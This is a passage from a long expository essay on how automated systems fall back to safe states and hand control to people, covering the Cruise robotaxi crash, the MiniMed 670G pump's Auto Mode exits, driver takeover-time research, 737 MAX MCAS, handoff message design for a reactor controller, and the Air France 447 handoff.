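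One bad upload both triggered a spacecraft's waiting state and disabled the antenna setting it relied on. Nobody noticed the wrong antenna angle for five months because the spacecraft used it only in that state. Designers should therefore check that a single error cannot cause both an emergency and the failure of the response to it, and should test the waiting state's settings regularly. People can also make things worse once a spacecraft is in a protective mode, as controllers did when they lost contact with the SOHO solar observatory in 1998.

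### The Cruise crash

Mars Global Surveyor waited in a state that harmed it. In the Cruise crash, the car stopped and should have stayed there, but it moved again before anyone could look.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

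Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car followed its programming for a side collision, which was to move to the outermost lane and stop. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. The software worked out where the impact was from its record of the object's position just before contact. By then the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software recorded a side impact.

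A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for that kind of stop, but the map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software did not accept the position. The car stopped only because the woman's body resisted its motion, which made one wheel turn out of step with the others. This mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it came to rest 3 seconds later. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a safety engineer's review of the published evidence, says the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

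The degraded-state scale could not have prevented the pullover, because it measures the car's own abilities. Nothing on the car had broken and it was fully able to pull over, but doing so was dangerous because of what was underneath it.

Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona who could see and hear what the car's cameras and microphones recorded. They connected within about 5 seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving. If the car had stayed still for even 10 seconds, they would have been connected before it moved, although they would have needed longer to understand what had happened. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian should need a remote assistant's permission to move. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the lane quickly because of public criticism that its cars blocked traffic.

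Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. According to an internal interviewer's notes, one remote assistant saw the woman land on the car's hood and another saw the car pulling over. The lawyers who investigated for Cruise could not interview either of them. Cruise first classified the crash as minor, and the dragging was not widely known among its staff until an engineer posted a message at 3:45 the next morning. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

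Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). The company estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It said the updated software would have kept the car still on October 2.

The update improves how the car classifies collisions, but a car that misclassifies one could still drive off. Koopman recommends that the car not move until someone has looked, which protects people even when the software is wrong. However, more cars would then block traffic after minor collisions, and other vehicles might run into them.

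### Is a car stopped in a traffic lane safe?

SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot finish a trip. The definition requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible.

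Under that definition, a car that stops in a busy lane has arguably reached a minimal risk condition. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a response to the Waymo robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. He had already spent four years arguing for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify.

Smith's argument depends on the difference between a level 3 car, which may rely on a person to take over when it cannot continue, and a level 4 car, which must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. He accepts that a car waiting for remote assistance is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a condition. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he considers level 3 arguably the better label. A car that blocks a lane until someone helps is relying on a person to complete its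 fallback.

A looser definition can also be defended. A car that has lost its main driving system may be able to do nothing except brake. If stopping in a traffic lane never counted as a minimal risk condition, that car would have none it could reach. A strict rule could also encourage manufacturers to make cars drive to the roadside even when they are damaged or can't interpret their surroundings correctly, the manoeuvre that injured the woman in San Francisco.

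Another argument for the loose definition is that J3016 classifies systems, and Koopman notes that safety is outside its stated scope. On this view, regulators should decide which stops are acceptable, and the standard should only name them. Koopman does not defend the loose definition. He calls a minimal risk condition "at best, a relative statement", but he thinks a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is worth the disruption to traffic.

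Smith's comparison with a human driver rebuts much of the argument for a loose minimum standard. A driver whose engine and steering have failed also stops in the lane, as does one who has just hit someone. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver in the Cruise car's position would not have driven on without investigating. But a driver who is only unsure what to do at an odd intersection does not stay stopped in the middle of it. A minimum standard based on this comparison would allow a car to stay stopped where the Cruise car should have, but would rule out long pauses caused only by uncertainty.

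The comparison is less useful for deciding how long a stop may last. Blocking a lane for twenty seconds while a remote assistant checks under the car is very different from blocking it for twenty minutes because no assistant is free. It would make sense to set a time limit on stops in a traffic lane, after which the car moves to a safer place if it can do so safely, or the company sends someone to move it. Smith regrets that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition". That name would fit the loose definition better, but it would not settle which stops qualify.

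### An insulin pump with a 90-minute limit

The Medtronic MiniMed 670G insulin pump has a set time limit on its waiting state and a defined next step. People with type 1 diabetes need a steady background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, so a pump cannot safely stop for long. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose until the person loses consciousness. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, the 670G was the first commercially available system of its kind, in 2017. In Auto Mode, it adjusts the basal supply using readings from a glucose sensor worn on the body, but the user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

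Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes the fallback. The pump delivers insulin at a constant rate, which it calculates from the user's delivery history, and ignores the current sensor readings. Several conditions trigger this state:

- The pump has delivered insulin at its minimum limit for 2.5 hours or at its maximum for 4 hours.
- The sensor may be reading too low.
- A blood glucose value that the user enters differs from the sensor's reading by 35% or more.
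- No sensor data has arrived for more than 5 minutes.

If the problem remains after 90 minutes, the pump switches to Manual Mode, where it delivers basal insulin at preset rates and the user manages the rest. Some alarms, such as the one for blocked insulin flow, end Auto Mode directly.

The constant rate is a good waiting state for a sensor fault because it does not depend on the sensor. The outline of the Auto Mode symbol on the screen changes when the pump is in this state, and by default the pump alerts the user when it needs a blood glucose reading. The 90-minute limit matters because a rate based on past needs may be wrong on a day when the user exercises or is ill.

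According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, once the pump leaves Auto Mode, a user who wants it to suspend insulin automatically when glucose is low must switch that feature on. Someone who sleeps through the alarm may therefore spend the rest of the night without that protection.

*10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* found that children and adolescents averaged 5.1 of these exits a week over three months. The rate fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month, or about one every 40 hours. The users may have learned to prevent some exits, but even the lower rate means frequent interruptions from a system meant to reduce the work of managing diabetes.

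The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reported that nearly a fifth of first-time users had stopped using the pump, mainly because of its technical demands. A report from the same conference, medwireNews' *Real-world data highlight closed-loop frustrations for youth users* (2019), found that nearly two in five of a group of 93 children and adolescents had abandoned automatic delivery. Both quote the same researcher and apparently describe the same study. The figures may differ because a person can stop using automatic delivery and keep the pump.

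*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) followed 71 children who used automatic insulin delivery. Ten stopped during the study, according to the medical news site the limbic. Families complained of frequent alarms and exits from Auto Mode, lost sleep, extra work and having no way to follow a child's glucose in real time, and five participants stopped for such reasons. Yet 32 of the 38 patients and families who answered a survey said glucose control was better in Auto Mode.

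Use also varied with age. In a US study of 276 users reported by the limbic, adults aged 26 to 49 used automatic delivery 79% of the time and those aged 60 or over used it 85% of the time. Their use held steady for a year. Children and young adults used it 71% of the time, and their use declined.

These studies link exits to people giving up the system, but they cannot show how much the exits contributed. The same users also had to deal with alarms and finger-prick tests to calibrate the sensor, which *670G Clinical Experience*, a conference abstract on 84 patients, identifies as major concerns. Still, the complaints suggest that a waiting state can be medically safe but too burdensome if people have to respond to it several times a week. Bainbridge thought that frequent alarms would at least keep operators in practice, but a pump user can switch the automation off.

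Medtronic later reduced the number of exits. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that users of a newer system averaged 1.2 exits a week. About 0.5 of those occurred when the fallback timed out because the user had not calibrated the sensor or the sensor had expired. About a quarter of all exits happened overnight. A limit longer than 90 minutes would let more users sleep until morning, but they would spend more of the night receiving insulin at a rate that isn't based on their current glucose.

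## How much time does a person need?

The timing rule allowed the reactor's operator 10 minutes to respond. That time has to cover four steps. The operator cannot speed up the fifth step, which comes after them.

| Step | In the reactor | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear the alarm and get to the panel | 2 minutes |
| Understand | Work out what has failed and why the restarts did not help | 5 minutes |
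| Decide | Choose between the spare cooling line and cutting the feed | 1 minute |
| Act | Operate the valves and check that they moved | 2 minutes |
| Wait | The temperature stops rising | 5 minutes |

In a car, the same steps take seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver who perceives a signal, processes it, chooses a response, gets hands and feet back to the controls, and then steers or brakes. In Zhang's own experiments, moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the request. In a control room, understanding the fault is probably the slowest step, because the controls are close by and the automatic controller has already failed to clear the fault.

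### What takeover time leaves out

Most research on automated driving measures takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input. Studies usually count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles.

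A simulator can record takeover time precisely, but takeover time does not show whether the driver understood the situation. A driver who looks up, sees brake lights and brakes hard has a short takeover time but may not know what is in the next lane. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers managed to brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

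Regaining full control takes much longer than making the first input. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation switched itself off, and their steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle. They had no advance warning, which may have slowed them.

A short takeover time can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues point out that people react fastest in emergencies. They also cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely.

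### Time limits in four industries

Figures for the time a person needs, or methods for estimating it, have been published for nuclear stations, process plants, aircraft and cars. The main sources are the US nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's NUREG-1852 (2007), the process industry's alarm standard ANSI/ISA-18.2, the US certification guidance behind the Boeing 737 MAX, and UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping.

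| Setting | Time for the person | Basis | If the person is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear station, accident | Roughly 5 to 30 minutes, depending on the event and the place of the action | Fixed minimums | The designer must automate any action that cannot wait that long |
| Nuclear station, fire | The time a crew takes in a drill, plus a margin | Measurement at the plant | The plant cannot rely on the action |
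| Process plant, alarm | Often at least 10 minutes in the control room | Analysis of each alarm | A separate shutdown system acts, if the plant has one |
| Boeing 737 MAX, unwanted nose-down trim | About 4 seconds | Assumption about trained pilots | The aircraft may become uncontrollable |
| Automated lane keeping | At least 10 seconds | Fixed minimum | The car stops itself |

Under ANSI/ANS-58.8, a designer who wants to rely on an operator instead of automatic equipment must show that the accident leaves the operator at least the standard's minimum time to act. The minimum is longer for rarer and more serious accidents, and for actions outside the control room, because someone has to get there. These minimums are design allowances, and a trained crew will often act sooner. Under German practice, which is stricter, automatic systems are expected to control an accident for the first 30 minutes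 without help.

NUREG-1852 deals with actions that staff take by hand after a fire, such as opening a valve whose cables have burned. The plant times a crew doing the job and compares the result with the time available. A successful drill shows that one crew can do the job under those conditions. Extra time is needed to allow for what the drill cannot reproduce, including smoke, stress, equipment that sticks and a slower crew. An expert panel suggested allowing about twice the drill time, so a job that takes 12 minutes in a drill would need about 24 minutes.

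ANSI/ISA-18.2 sets no single figure. For each alarm, engineers work out how long the operator has before it is too late to act, allowing for the plant's delay in responding. If that time is too short, they set the alarm to sound earlier or automate the response. Ten minutes is a common rule of thumb for an action in the control room, and companies allow more if someone must go out into the plant. The rule applies when the operator is free to deal with the alarm. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, treats an average of one alarm every 10 minutes as acceptable in steady operation. At a higher rate, an operator has less than 10 minutes for each alarm.

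### The four-second assumption

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it promptly, as they would other faults that move the stabilizer. US certification guidance allowed Boeing to assume that they would respond within about four seconds. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to such a fault in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

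In a September 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the assumption. Boeing had tested pilots' responses by moving the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore dealt only with the moving stabilizer, while the crews who crashed also had a control column shaking to warn of a stall, and warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The board recommended that manufacturers, when estimating how pilots will respond to a failure, account for every alert it would set off.

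Four seconds may be a reasonable assumption for pulling back on the controls, but it is much less plausible for working out which of several warnings matters and then switching off the right system. The assumption has a similar weakness to takeover time, because a pilot who reacts quickly may not have found the cause.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 has governed automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. To hand control back to the driver, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver has not responded, it must escalate the warning within 4 seconds, and it must wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car itself (a "minimum risk manoeuvre"). A severe failure can justify stopping sooner.

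When the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. The car must also keep driving and deal with any imminent collision during the 10 seconds. In that time it covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

This makes the regulation's 10 seconds different from the time budgets in most driving experiments. In a typical experiment, an obstacle blocks the lane and the car will hit it after 7 seconds unless the driver acts. Under the regulation, if the driver misses the deadline, the car should start braking to a stop. The design therefore does not depend on every driver reacting quickly, though stopping on a fast road may still be dangerous.

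### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 group averages for takeover time, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual times varied more than these averages.

The overall mean takeover time is probably too low for ordinary driving. Some experiments left out drivers who never reacted, because those drivers had no takeover time to record. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers are about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Someone who owns an automated car might go months between takeover requests, and so get less practice. Only five of the studies used a real car.

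The longest average was 19.8 seconds, in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They presumably saw no reason to hurry.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied takeovers without time pressure, such as a planned exit from a motorway. They had 26 drivers use an automated car in a simulator, once while watching the system and once while reading a newspaper. Reading made the drivers slower to take over and their times more variable. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and the researchers wanted designers to consider the whole range instead of only the average.

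*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared the simulator with a real road. Twelve people drove a Tesla on English motorways and took over when a screen told them to. Their median time was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 in the simulator, and their slowest takeover took 15.41 seconds. The comparison can't show that people are quicker in real cars, because the conditions differed. The road drivers had extra training and a safety driver beside them, and the researchers did not encourage them to take their hands off the wheel. They could also take over by steering or braking, while drivers in the simulator had to press a button. Some people were slow on the road even though they were expecting the request, which came every 30 to 45 seconds.

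Professional test drivers are much faster. Google reported an average response time of 0.84 seconds over 272 events on public roads. Watching for failures was their job, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter reading email would respond.

### What slows drivers down

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is stronger evidence of cause than comparing one experiment with another.

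| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at something hands-free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
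| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better supported, because it appeared in all three of the paper's methods of analysis. The paper recommends that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and suggests a mounted screen instead.

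Age had no consistent effect. Older people have slower simple reactions, but in an experiment they may compensate by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

Sleep is a more serious problem than these averages suggest, because a driver who closes their eyes for an experiment is still awake. A sleeping driver may not take over at all, so a car that relies on a prompt response needs a way to detect sleep before it makes the request.

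### Does a longer time budget help?

Drivers with more time usually take longer to make their first input. This seems like a disadvantage only if the goal is a short takeover time. Zhang and colleagues explain the delay by distinguishing how fast people can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking control.

A very short time limit clearly doesn't give people enough time to take control. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis from the Southampton group, describes an experiment in which drivers who had 2 seconds took 4.3 seconds on average. When drivers in the same experiment had 30 seconds, they averaged 8.7 seconds on one occasion and 6.8 on another. In another experiment, drivers who had 8 seconds performed about as well as people who had been driving manually throughout.

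Past that point, the evidence is less consistent. Earlier reviews estimated that a fully distracted driver needs at least about 7 seconds, or considered 10 adequate. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments whose recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Most of these recommendations are hard to interpret as optimal. In six experiments, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, and two others tested only one. Testing longer budgets might have led to longer recommendations.

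One of the six studies gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over. The average time to their first input rose from 2.1 seconds when they had 3 seconds to 3.0 when they had 7, and stayed between 3.0 and 3.5 when they had longer. Drivers given 15 seconds therefore had about 12 left after their first input, compared with 4 for those given 7. If the extra time improved their driving, as the recommendation implies, most of the benefit must have come from the time after the first input, which takeover studies don't count.

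Liang and colleagues also argue that a time budget can be too long. They propose a curve in which results improve as the budget grows, peak, and then decline slowly, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm or lose concentration. They based the curve on a qualitative reading of the literature and have not measured it. Preferences also differ. One experiment tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable, while older drivers in another preferred 45 seconds over 15.

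Whether a long time budget does harm also depends on what the request asks for. A driver told to take over immediately, with no visible reason, may well ignore the request. A message that the motorway ends in two minutes, followed by a firmer request later, gives the driver time to prepare without demanding an early takeover.

### Why the average is the wrong target

Takeover times are skewed toward long times. Most people respond at similar speeds, but a few take far longer, and equally extreme fast responses can't offset them because a response time can't be less than zero.

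The simulator results of Eriksson and colleagues show how much this matters. The median was 4.56 seconds, and the middle half of the times fell within a span of 1.63 seconds. The paper describes the distribution as log-normal, a standard skewed curve. A log-normal curve fitted to those two figures has a mean of about 4.7 seconds and gives these results:

| Time allowed | Drivers who have not yet made a first input |
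|---|---|
| 4.7 seconds (the mean) | 45% |
| 6 seconds | 15% |
| 7 seconds | 5% |
| 8 seconds | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 0.1% |

A budget set at the mean would fail nearly half of the drivers. The other rows understate how many would fail, because they leave no time to act after the first input. If a driver needs another 3 seconds to steer round an obstacle, a 7-second budget leaves 4 seconds for the takeover, and 69% of drivers would take longer than that.

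These drivers were not in a hurry, and many would have been faster in an emergency. The percentages illustrate the problem but don't predict crashes.

The curve is least reliable at its slow end. It implies that a takeover as slow as 25.75 seconds should happen less than once in ten billion attempts, yet one occurred in an experiment with 26 drivers. An engineer who relied on the curve would still conclude that 10 seconds was enough for 99.9% of people. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution from their own data that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, and that averages cannot establish what time budget is safe.

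Other researchers have nevertheless used the average as a safety threshold. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes 2.72 seconds as "generally considered the minimum time required" to regain control safely. But about half of drivers would need longer than the average, and the figure measures only the time to a driver's first input. This mistake does not affect the paper's main finding that, in tests of two real cars, takeover requests came only about half a second before the car left its lane, which is too late by any of these measures.

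If the reactor's operators needed 10 minutes on average, and their times were similarly skewed, a call at minute 5 would come too late in nearly half of all cases. The designer should instead choose a time that nearly all operators can meet under realistic conditions.

### Adaptive time budgets

A fixed budget long enough for the slowest driver is longer than most people need. An adaptive time budget tries to avoid this by estimating how long a particular driver will take in a particular situation, then adding a margin:

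time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has left after the first input to complete the manoeuvre. Predictions can draw on the driver's hand position, gaze and past behaviour, as well as the traffic. A driver watching the road might get 8 seconds, while one typing on a phone might get 11.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find how much time should remain after a driver takes over. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took control nine times from a car travelling at 100 km/h, with an obstacle 7 seconds ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task the drivers were doing. Nobody crashed, and drivers performed best and felt safest when 5 to 6 seconds remained after the takeover.

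However, every driver had the same 7 seconds, so only those who took over within 1 or 2 seconds had 5 or 6 left. Those drivers may have been more alert or faced easier situations. An adaptive budget depends on slow drivers doing as well as fast ones when the car allows them a few more seconds, which the experiment does not show.

The researchers also asked drivers how much time they would have liked, and based a rule on the answers. If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds to it. Otherwise it adds 5.30. Oddly, this gives a driver predicted to take 3.1 seconds a total of 8.40 seconds, almost a second less than the 9.35 given to a driver predicted to take 3.0. The same paper contains a straight-line formula that would avoid this drop, in which the preferred time rises steadily with takeover time.

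On average, the rule came 13% closer to the drivers' preferences than a fixed budget of 7 seconds. That is a modest gain, especially since the rule was based on the same drivers' answers. Most of them wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done nearly as well, but the researchers did not test one. They acknowledge that no driver experienced an adaptive budget.

An adaptive budget also cannot give the driver more time than the event allows. If a car detects an obstacle 5 seconds ahead and predicts that the driver needs 9 seconds, it can use that prediction only to decide to brake by itself. The method works best for events that the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway or a change in the weather. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should give drivers more time by using longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles.

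Overestimating the driver's takeover time by 3 seconds may cause some annoyance, but underestimating it by 3 seconds could cause a crash. An underestimate would also make blame harder to assign, because the manufacturer might argue that the driver responded too slowly, and the driver might reply that the car misjudged how long they would need. Liang and colleagues expect these disputes to depend heavily on the car's data recorder.

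A plant could use a simpler version without predicting anyone's reactions. If the reactor's operator is at the panel and needs 6 minutes, the controller can keep trying until minute 9. If the operator is elsewhere on the site and needs 12 minutes, the controller must call by minute 3. The controller needs only the operator's location, which a badge reader or a button on the panel could supply more reliably than a camera can measure a driver's attention.

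### Cars with conditional automation

Conditional automation, or level 3, lets a driver stop watching the road until the car signals the driver to take over. Few manufacturers have sold it. Honda leased about 100 such cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for speeds up to 60 km/h, later offered it in California and Nevada, and raised the German limit to 95 km/h in 2025. Drive Pilot gives the driver 10 seconds to take over. In 2024, BMW introduced a system for the 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h.

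In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz said it would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class for the time being. Press reports cited weak demand and high cost. BMW reportedly planned to drop its system from the revised 7 Series, so private buyers in Europe probably have few, if any, new level 3 cars to choose from in late 2026. China approved two level 3 models in December 2025, but only for trials on designated roads.

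Both German companies have turned to driver assistance that can steer, brake and change lanes while the driver keeps watching the road. These systems may also prompt the driver to step in, but they do not guarantee a minimum time to respond, because the driver is supposed to be ready at every moment.

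## What must the person be told?

The reactor's operator has 10 minutes to respond and spends half of that time working out what has failed and why the restarts did not help. The controller's records already contain much of this information. If the message that calls the operator includes it, the operator can begin by checking a diagnosis instead of making one.

The message should give the operator the information needed for three decisions. The first is whether there is time to investigate before acting, which depends on how close the temperature is to the limit, how fast it is rising, and what the controller will do if nobody responds. The second is whether to try another restart. For this, the message should include the number of attempts and the result of each, because a pump that ran for two minutes before tripping probably has a different fault from one that tripped immediately. The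 third is whether to use the spare cooling line or cut the feed, for which the operator needs to know what has failed, what is still uncertain, and which actions are permitted.

Zhu and colleagues propose a similar record for their software agents, which can hand an unfinished office task to a person. The table compares it with the list for the reactor, assuming that the fault occurs at 14:00 and the controller calls a person at 14:05.

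| Item | In the reactor | Nearest item in the record for software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | 45 degrees below the limit, rising 3 degrees a minute | Known effects |
| What failed | The main coolant pump | None |
| What the controller tried, and the result | Six restarts, each ending in a trip | Requests made, known effects, resources used |
| What is uncertain | Why the pump trips | Unresolved alternatives |
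| Time left | Act by 14:15 | None |
| Permitted actions | Open the spare line, cut the feed or shut down | Permitted next actions |
| If nobody acts | The controller starts a shutdown at 14:15 | None |

The record oddly leaves out the time remaining, even though the agents' tasks have deadlines. It includes the resources already used, but an operator would also need the limits to work out what was left. Unlike the reactor list, the record includes the parts of the job still to be done. In a plant, these could be a half-finished batch or another unit waiting for the product, and the message should include them if they would affect the choice between cutting the feed and shutting down.

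The most useful item in the record is the list of possibilities not yet ruled out. Someone who finds no invoice and creates one may end up with two if the first request is still in progress. Similarly, if a valve takes two minutes to open, a plant operator who sees no flow after one minute may conclude that the valve has failed. The message should therefore separate the commands the controller has sent from the results instruments have measured.

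Zhu and colleagues did not test their record on operators. Like the tests of engineering agents, theirs ended at the handoff.

### A good and a bad message

A programmer who writes the message from the controller's point of view might produce this:

> RECOVERY FAILED (6/6). ERROR 4107. OPERATOR INTERVENTION REQUIRED.

Everything in it is true, but it describes the controller, and the operator has to deal with a reactor. A more useful message would be:

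> **Reactor 1 has lost cooling and needs action by 14:15.** Coolant flow reads zero. The temperature is 45 degrees below the limit, rising 3 degrees a minute, and will reach the limit at 14:20. The main coolant pump tripped at 14:00. Six restarts failed. Each time, the pump ran for under 10 seconds and tripped on high motor current. The cause of the high current is unknown. Nobody has tried the spare cooling line, and its valve reads shut. From this panel you can open the spare line, cut the feed or shut down. The controller is holding all valves and will not restart the pump. If nobody acts by 14:15, it will start a shutdown.

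The deadline is a clock time because "10 minutes left" would be wrong by the time an operator returned from the other end of the control room. It is the last moment when acting would still help, because an operator told only that the temperature will reach the limit at 14:20 might wait too long.

The motor current is worth including because it makes a seized bearing a more likely cause than a brief dip in voltage, so a seventh restart is probably pointless. The line about the spare cooling system is worth including because an operator who reads that recovery has failed could easily assume that the controller had tried everything, when it had only been permitted to restart the pump.

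The message gives two measurements because a single measurement could be wrong. If the flow sensor had failed, it would read zero while the reactor stayed cool. A rising temperature makes a real loss of cooling much more likely.

The last line shows who is controlling what. Without it, the operator might adjust a valve that the controller was about to move. The line also lets an operator who is busy with a worse problem elsewhere choose to let the reactor shut itself down.

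### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In their final report, France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the handoff to the pilots almost second by second.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic throttle did, and the copilot in the right seat took the controls.

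| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot pulls the nose up, and the stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13 to 20 seconds | He reads out the fault messages |
| 31 seconds | The left airspeed display becomes correct again |
| 42 seconds | The flight director, a guide to where to point the nose, reappears and calls for a slight climb |
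| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 97 seconds | The captain returns |
| 100 seconds | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| About 130 seconds | The pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 263 seconds | The recording ends |

The crew could learn from the disconnection and the messages that the autopilot and automatic throttle were off and that the flight controls had changed to a mode called alternate law. In this mode the software no longer reliably prevents a stall, the condition in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The flight computers had rejected the speed measurements because they disagreed, but the screen showed only the consequences and no message named this cause.

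The crew worked out within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), a set of slides on the investigation, they never connected the loss with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. A short message such as "Airspeed unreliable: hold pitch and thrust" would have given them both the cause and the first action.

The crew lost time reading the messages they did have. The screen ranked messages by priority, and new ones rapidly displaced old ones. When the copilot was partway through reading them aloud, the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute. BEA concluded that the reading took attention away from the fault and the flight path, and that none of the messages helped the crew identify the problem.

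The cockpit was also noisy. In the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, an alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 seconds and the stall warning for 2. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning, and BEA could not rule out that they had failed to recognise it. The pilot may instead have thought the aircraft was going too fast. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the cockpit had no direct display of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall.

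### A warning that stopped at the wrong time

The A330's stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated its other readings as invalid. The aircraft was by then so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the speed readings became valid and the warning returned. Someone going by the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall.

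The BEA considered it probably too late to recover the aircraft by then, so this behaviour does not by itself explain the crash. But it shows why a message needs to distinguish a hazard that has ended from one the sensor can no longer detect. In the reactor, a temperature alarm should not clear just because its sensor has failed.

The flight director may have done more damage. It shows green bars on the main display, and a pilot who lines the aircraft symbol up with them follows the path the software calculated. After disconnecting, the autopilot and automatic throttle stay off until a pilot switches them back on. But the bars disappeared and returned by themselves several times, and BEA thought that each return made them look more trustworthy.

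In cruise, the flight director bars had shown the pilot how to hold a constant altitude, but when they returned just before the stall, they showed him how to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Only a small mode display showed the change, and neither copilot called it out. The pilot was therefore hearing a warning that required him to lower the nose while looking at bars that directed him to raise it. This is why the procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching off the flight director.

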